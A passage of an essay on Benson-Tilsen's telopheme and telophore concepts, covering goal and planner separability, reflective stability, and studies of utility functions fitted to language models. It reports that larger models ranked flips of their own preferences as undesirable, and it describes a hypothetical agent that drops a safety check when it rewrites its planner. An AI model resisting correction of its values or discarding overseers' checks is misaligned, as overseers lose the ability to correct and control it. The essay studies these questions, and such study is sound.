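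This shows that the telopheme depends on the telophore, but not that they are the same thing. The city council's order for a bridge depends on English in the same way, and you can still tell the order from the language. It helps that English stays the same while councillors draft new orders. But a growing mind may revise its goals and its means of referring to things at the same time, and then an observer has no fixed language in which to read the goal.

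In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) defends a related claim about people and gives a more definite mechanism. Before choosing, a person has to divide the possibilities into options and outcomes, and researchers call this division a state space. Aronowitz argues that it contains some of the person's values, as well as describing the world in which they pursue them.

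Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a convinced atheist. Masha's feelings and stated opinions are secular, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and still counts days from sunset. Someone who asked "spicy or not?" might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, and could resolve this by changing either her questions or her explicit values.

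The evidence for the view is indirect. Aronowitz cites a 2018 experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tended to press it when a moving figure changed direction, and German speakers didn't, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. So how people divide up the world depends on more than their current aims. But Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for abandoned values that survive in these divisions, as Masha's do.

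Another of her examples can be read differently. Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He sorts the windows into single- and double-pane, and picks double because it is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters far more, but he doesn't think to sort by it. If he keeps failing in this way, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. But if a friend reminded him about coatings, and he was dismayed and changed his order, his choice would look like an ordinary mistake, as when the garden agent had its probabilities swapped. If he shrugged instead, "ambivalent" would describe him better.

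Aronowitz doesn't extend the claim to every agent. She describes a maze-solving program whose designer first sets a reward for getting out quickly, then picks the state space that best balances the quality of the plans against the computation needed to find them. In this case the values are all in the reward, because the way the maze is divided up follows from it. Her argument also doesn't apply to ideal agents, which don't need to simplify. The distinction therefore still holds for the classical Cartesian agent that Benson-Tilsen started from, but it is in doubt for people, whose ways of dividing up the world come partly from habit, language and upbringing.

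### Separating a goal from a planner

Even in the garden agent, the parts are hard to tell apart. The agent scores planting at 9 and paving at 2, and takes the higher score. If both parts are reversed, a garden gets −10, planting scores −9 and paving −2, and the agent takes the *lower* score, so it still plants. Maximising U and minimising −U lead to the same choice in every situation, so nobody who watches the agent can tell whether it wants gardens and picks the best plan or hates them and picks the plan it scores lowest.

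In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They represent a person as a reward function R, which scores actions in situations, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the behaviour.

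Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, doesn't help. Reversing both parts of the pair barely lengthens the program, since it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible. One combines a planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does anyway, which makes everyone perfectly rational.

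They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, which behaviour alone can't supply. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they presumably share such assumptions already.

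The theorem doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen's distinction, because it is about what an observer can infer from behaviour, while he is asking about the structure that produces the behaviour. Someone who looks inside the garden agent can see whether it stores 10 or −10 and whether it chooses the higher or the lower score. They can also distinguish it from the agent that follows the rule "always plant", which behaves identically but uses no utilities.

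But looking inside the agent doesn't settle every case. If a specifier leaves the utilities alone but makes the agent choose the outcome with the lower score, the agent paves, just as it would if the utilities were swapped. The agent has no more reason to regret one change than the other. With only two outcomes, the step that picks a score could be called the rudder as reasonably as the utilities could.

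When a third outcome is possible, the utilities can control more of the result than the choice between the highest and lowest score can. Suppose the agent could also build a playground, which it rates 5, and that each policy reliably produces its own outcome. Taking the highest score gets a garden and taking the lowest gets a car park, so neither setting gets a playground, but changing the utilities can get any of the three. This difference grows with the number of outcomes. An observer can therefore have a good reason to call one part the goal, but the strength of that reason depends on how much the parts differ, and they may differ much less in a mind that nobody designed.

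### The case for leaving the terms loose

A critic could fairly object that a term is too vague to use if its boundaries move whenever someone tests them. *Ah Motiva 2* contains a reply, although Benson-Tilsen is defending the idea of values there, not the three terms by name. He grants that a precise definition has advantages, because it directs attention to clear cases, stays the same during the analysis and suits formal methods. But he thinks settling on one notion of value now would prevent the growth that makes the idea worth pursuing. He prefers several provisional concepts that together mark out a region, and he calls the idea of values "promissory" because using it is a bet that revising it will lead to better concepts.

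The history of chemistry offers some support. Lavoisier held that all acids contain oxygen, and a chemist who made this the definition would have had to exclude hydrochloric acid, which contains none. Chemists dropped the definition but kept the looser idea of an acid. However, they could test a substance whatever they called it, and a provisional concept needs a comparable test that it could fail.

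Benson-Tilsen's test is that a good concept of values should make it useful to ask how a mind could have values that let people specify the direction of its ultimate effects. A telopheme that turned out to be the whole mind would fail this test, because people would have no distinct part of the mind to adjust.

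## What the terms change in questions about an AI's values

Someone who asks what an AI's values are usually expects a list that might include honesty and helpfulness. Benson-Tilsen's terms divide the request into three questions. Does any element of the AI specify its goal? What makes that element govern what the AI does? Has the process that builds both of them finished? A list helps only with what the goal is. It doesn't show whether the AI acts on the listed values, or whether the list will still be accurate next year.

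These questions are easy to answer for the garden agent because its utilities specify the goal, its scoring rule applies them, and its designer is no longer involved. They are much harder for an AI that developers train on data rather than write rule by rule. Benson-Tilsen thinks they can't be answered separately for a mind that grows naturally, because you can't understand a telopheme without understanding its telophore, and one tangled process may build both.

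### What lasts in a mind that keeps changing

He looks past the stated goal because of an argument about reflective stability, the property of surviving when a mind examines and changes itself. He argues that a highly capable mind must have a source of knowledge, and that gaining this knowledge changes the mind deeply. Deep change means that strong goal-pursuits act on everything in the mind, including its architecture, data formats and concepts, so nothing stays unless it has to. People who want a machine to keep some property, such as not killing everyone, therefore need to know what can last in such a mind. An element that sets the mind's goals must do so in a way that also keeps the element in place.

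Suppose the garden agent's designer adds a separate check that stops it from digging near a water main. The agent later rewrites its planner to run faster. It leaves out the check, which slows it down and doesn't help it reach outcomes with higher utility. If a burst main had a low utility, the agent would have had a reason to keep avoiding one, however often it rewrote the planner.

Benson-Tilsen considered a Bayesian learner as a possible counterexample, since its beliefs change but its rule for updating them stays the same. He denied that it solves the problem, because he thinks the agency you can write down is not the true agency. In his view, a program written as a Bayesian updater would rewrite itself until the hypotheses it really considered were no longer the items stored under the label "hypotheses". This is hard to reconcile with his own essay, which used Bayesian updating as the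 example of a process that an observer could rely on without knowing what it had learned.

One reader doubted that even an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen said he had no idea what happens in the limit, but guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important senses. Under *We are confused about agency*, he gives himself as an example, saying he is keen to change radically in the long run but thinks he could permanently decide never to torture a person pointlessly.

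The argument depends most on the step from gaining knowledge to changing deeply, which Benson-Tilsen supports mainly with analogies, such as the difference between human culture and just another species. A reader found that step too unclear to analyse. A practical alternative is for people to stay in charge of how the AI updates its goals. The stability would then come partly from those people, as it does for the garden agent whose owner checks its settings every morning, and it would last only as long as they kept control.

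### Utility functions fitted to language models

The distinction can be applied to a current dispute about language models. The researchers involved don't use Benson-Tilsen's terms, and neither side has endorsed this interpretation of its results.

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as answers. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options because some models tend to pick the same letter when they have no clear preference.

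They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the answers. Their model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. If a garden had an average utility of 1, a car park had 0, and each had a variance of 0.25, the formula would predict that the model chooses the garden about 92 percent of the time.

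The fit improved as models grew. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triads formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triads. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and that some are disturbing. By their estimate, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

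Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of nationalities came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about every pairing of the 11 countries in that analysis, in both directions, three times. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. With a neutral midpoint added to the scale, it chose "No preference" every time.

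The two teams calculated the rankings differently: Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to different numbers of lives. Mazeika and colleagues also have a possible answer, because they had already observed that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. They found that GPT-4o's rankings of outcomes stayed much the same across seven languages, altered spelling and punctuation, different wordings of the question and different labels for the options. The forced answers are therefore stable in one sense. But a dinner guest who wants no hot drink may say "tea" whenever a waiter insists on tea or coffee, so the waiter can learn to predict the answer perfectly even though the guest would never get up to make tea.

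Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test of consistency. They took outcomes from the 2025 list and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a drug that eases a symptom to one that cures the disease. They compared every version on 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements and counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

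| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a dip from 50 to 48 percent at one step counts as a failure. Even so, the middle-sized model did best in both columns, and you would not expect that if coherence simply grew with scale. Letting a model reason before it answered helped more than making it larger.

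### Whether the fitted function governs anything

Even if later work removed all these inconsistencies and produced a function that predicted every choice, that function might not be a telopheme. A supermarket can fit a utility function to a customer's purchases and predict next week's basket, but editing the numbers in its database won't change what the customer buys. The function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted is likewise a description on the researchers' computers. A telopheme would have to be something inside the model that plays the function's role, and changing it would have to change the model's ultimate effects. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that behavioural tests in general indicate only how well a formal model fits the system.

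Part of the fit is guaranteed by how language models select tokens. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out, a model that must answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word) selects it by exactly the rule that economists call conditional logit. If the model's internal scores for "A" and "B" are a and b, the probability of "A" is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so scores of 2 and 0 give 88 percent. The answer to any single question therefore looks like a noisy choice of the option with the higher utility, even if the options are nonsense. The rule doesn't guarantee that one number per outcome works across thousands of pairings, because the score for a kayak could have depended on the option it was paired with. Mazeika and colleagues' discovery was therefore about how consistent the answers are.

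The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a model's internal activity. The probes could predict the fitted utilities, and did so more accurately in larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses it.

The best evidence for an element that helps govern a model's effects comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). The researchers trained a probe on two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to predict which of two tasks each would choose. They then altered the models' activity along the probe's direction to see whether the choices changed. They conclude that the direction is an evaluative representation, which by their criteria must, among other things, affect choices. That brings it closer to a telopheme than any fitted function. But a choice between two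 tasks is a small part of a model's effects. If preferences also depend on the persona the model has adopted, as the title indicates, whatever selects the persona may determine more of those effects than this direction does.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4 percent accuracy on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the writer had been promised.

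| First prompt compared with second | How often judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The confidence interval for 51.2 percent runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the promised outcomes made no detectable difference. The models did better work when asked to, so they were capable of it. Neither a wider gap between the two utilities nor letting the models reason about the essay task changed the result.

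In these tasks, the fitted function fails as a telopheme, however well it predicts answers. The models may still have goals that the function misses, such as following instructions. They also wrote worse when success would have funded something harmful, so consequences had some effect on their writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose those harms because training had probably taught models to avoid them, and they did not test the strongest models.

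Other results are more mixed. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found models' preferences reflected in their donation advice and refusals, but found mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated priorities with their moves in three social dilemmas. Without a persona prompt, the models' answers suggested more concern for others and the environment than their moves did. The fitted function seems to predict behaviour best in tasks that, like the original questions, ask a model which option it favours.

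### Whether the values are finished

Developers can also change the answers afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. It named its highest-utility option in 30.0 percent of its answers to open-ended questions, down from 36.6 percent. So the telotect of such a model still includes its developers, and any description of its values has to say when it was made.

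A model might have preferences about this too. Mazeika and colleagues had models rank futures in which one of their own preferences had flipped, and the larger models were more averse to large flips. If that aversion governed what a model did, the model would be trying to end its own construction. Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't indicate that present models actively resist such changes. The essay experiment is another reason for caution, because it shows that a model can rank an outcome highly and do nothing extra to get it.

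### Goals and machinery that come apart

The appeal for effort had the largest effect in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, which suggests the user's instruction as a different candidate for what states a language model's goal. The instruction is short relative to how much it determines, and a specifier can write it in plain English. But it lasts only as long as the conversation, and a model may refuse it.

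Mateusz Bagiński, one of the few people to have taken up Benson-Tilsen's terms, cited the telopheme essay in March 2026 for the idea of an agent with a "goal-shaped hole", which waits for someone to specify what it should do. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, such an agent is a telophore without a telopheme.

Bagiński was more interested in the reverse, a goal that lacks most of its machinery. He borrowed the idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who calls a virus a scaffolded reproducer because it copies itself with the machinery of the cell it infects. A "scaffolded agent" would be a goal with just enough structure to use machinery elsewhere. Bagiński doubted that a person with a hammer qualifies, since people have hands and brains that can find and use many tools, while a virus has to drift into the right cell. A commenter proposed the example of a hitchhiker, who reaches a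 destination by riding with drivers who are all going somewhere else. The same commenter wondered whether the idea also covers a door handle, which works only when somebody uses it to open the door. If it does, it covers almost any useful object and needs a tighter definition.

In a discussion in February 2026, Bagiński said that human goals take turns directing a person's planning, at most one at a time, while others monitor the active goal for actions that would set them back too much. A participant with a background in computational neuroscience agreed, saying that the brain can do only one piece of strategic thinking at a time.

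Another participant objected that drives also compete in parallel. At bedtime, a person can want to sleep because they are tired, want to sleep so that tomorrow goes well, and at the same time want to stay up because sleeping brings tomorrow closer. Bagiński agreed that such drives influence the decision, but thought they do far less modelling and planning than the goal in the slot, perhaps a thousandth as much.

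Who is right about the planning matters less for the telopheme. If goals take turns in the slot, you can predict what a person will do this afternoon from the goal that is there now. The person's ultimate effects depend on what selects the goal, which in people seems to include the competing drives. This fits Benson-Tilsen's view that humans have a telophore but no telopheme.

### Goals as models of a wanted world

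A utility function may also be the wrong kind of thing to look for. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) proposes replacing it with a goal-model, which is like a world model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea inchoate, since he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function can score any possible world, but usually by simple features such as how much people consume. An architect whose goal-model is a great cathedral knows how its parts should fit together, but may not know how to score a different cathedral, or how much chance of building one to give up for a chance of building the other. The architect keeps working towards the vision, as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. Goal-models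 work best when the goal is near. A school student who wants to run a large company first has to choose between plans, and Ngo suggests that people make such choices by protecting an identity, such as "I'm successful".

A commenter on *On Goal-Models* compared a utility function to a lookup table and a goal-model to the program that generates the table, and thought the program would work better when an agent's concepts change. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, the agent's old table had no entry for a fifth location. If the agent's goal had been a picture of itself with a wall on its right, it would have walked to the fifth location without a rule to translate the goal.

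A goal-model could therefore be a telopheme that lasts longer than a table of utilities. It might be harder to wield, since a specifier would have to supply a whole vision. It is also harder to separate from the telophore. In the theory that inspired Ngo, goals are models that "predict" the agent's own actions and thereby help produce them, so the same structure would both specify the goal and carry it out.

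### Whether to ask about minds in general

All of this assumes that it is worth asking what determines a mind's effects, as Benson-Tilsen did in April 2023. The exchange under *We are confused about agency* covers that question but not the three terms. The post's author compared it to asking what determines how an embryo or an ecosystem develops, which seems unlikely to have a short answer. Benson-Tilsen thought these were poor comparisons because an ecosystem is easily disrupted and won't correct itself, while a mind can direct itself, at least to a large degree. But he granted that the question may have no fully general answer, and that people may not need to understand all or most minds.

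The author also argued that designing one predictable system is easier than understanding every system. Programmers can write programs they can verify, even though no method can verify every program. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but held that designing even one suitable mind requires understanding minds somewhat more generally, though he didn't know how much more. The comparison with programming is strongest when people write the system themselves, but developers train language models. The disagreement over what Mazeika and colleagues measured shows how little developers can tell from the trained model.

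The author proposed studying trust directly, because people need to trust what an AI communicates to them and a corrigible AI has to trust the people who correct it. The author thought it would be a strategic mistake to study what a mind is when the goal is to understand what trust is. Benson-Tilsen's answer concerned reflective stability. He said that without understanding minds, you can't tell which of their elements will last, so you don't know what you would be trusting. The two programmes may overlap more than this exchange suggests. Benson-Tilsen argued in the telopheme essay that a mind's telophore includes the people who can modify it. If so, explaining why a machine would keep accepting correction would also explain part of its telophore.
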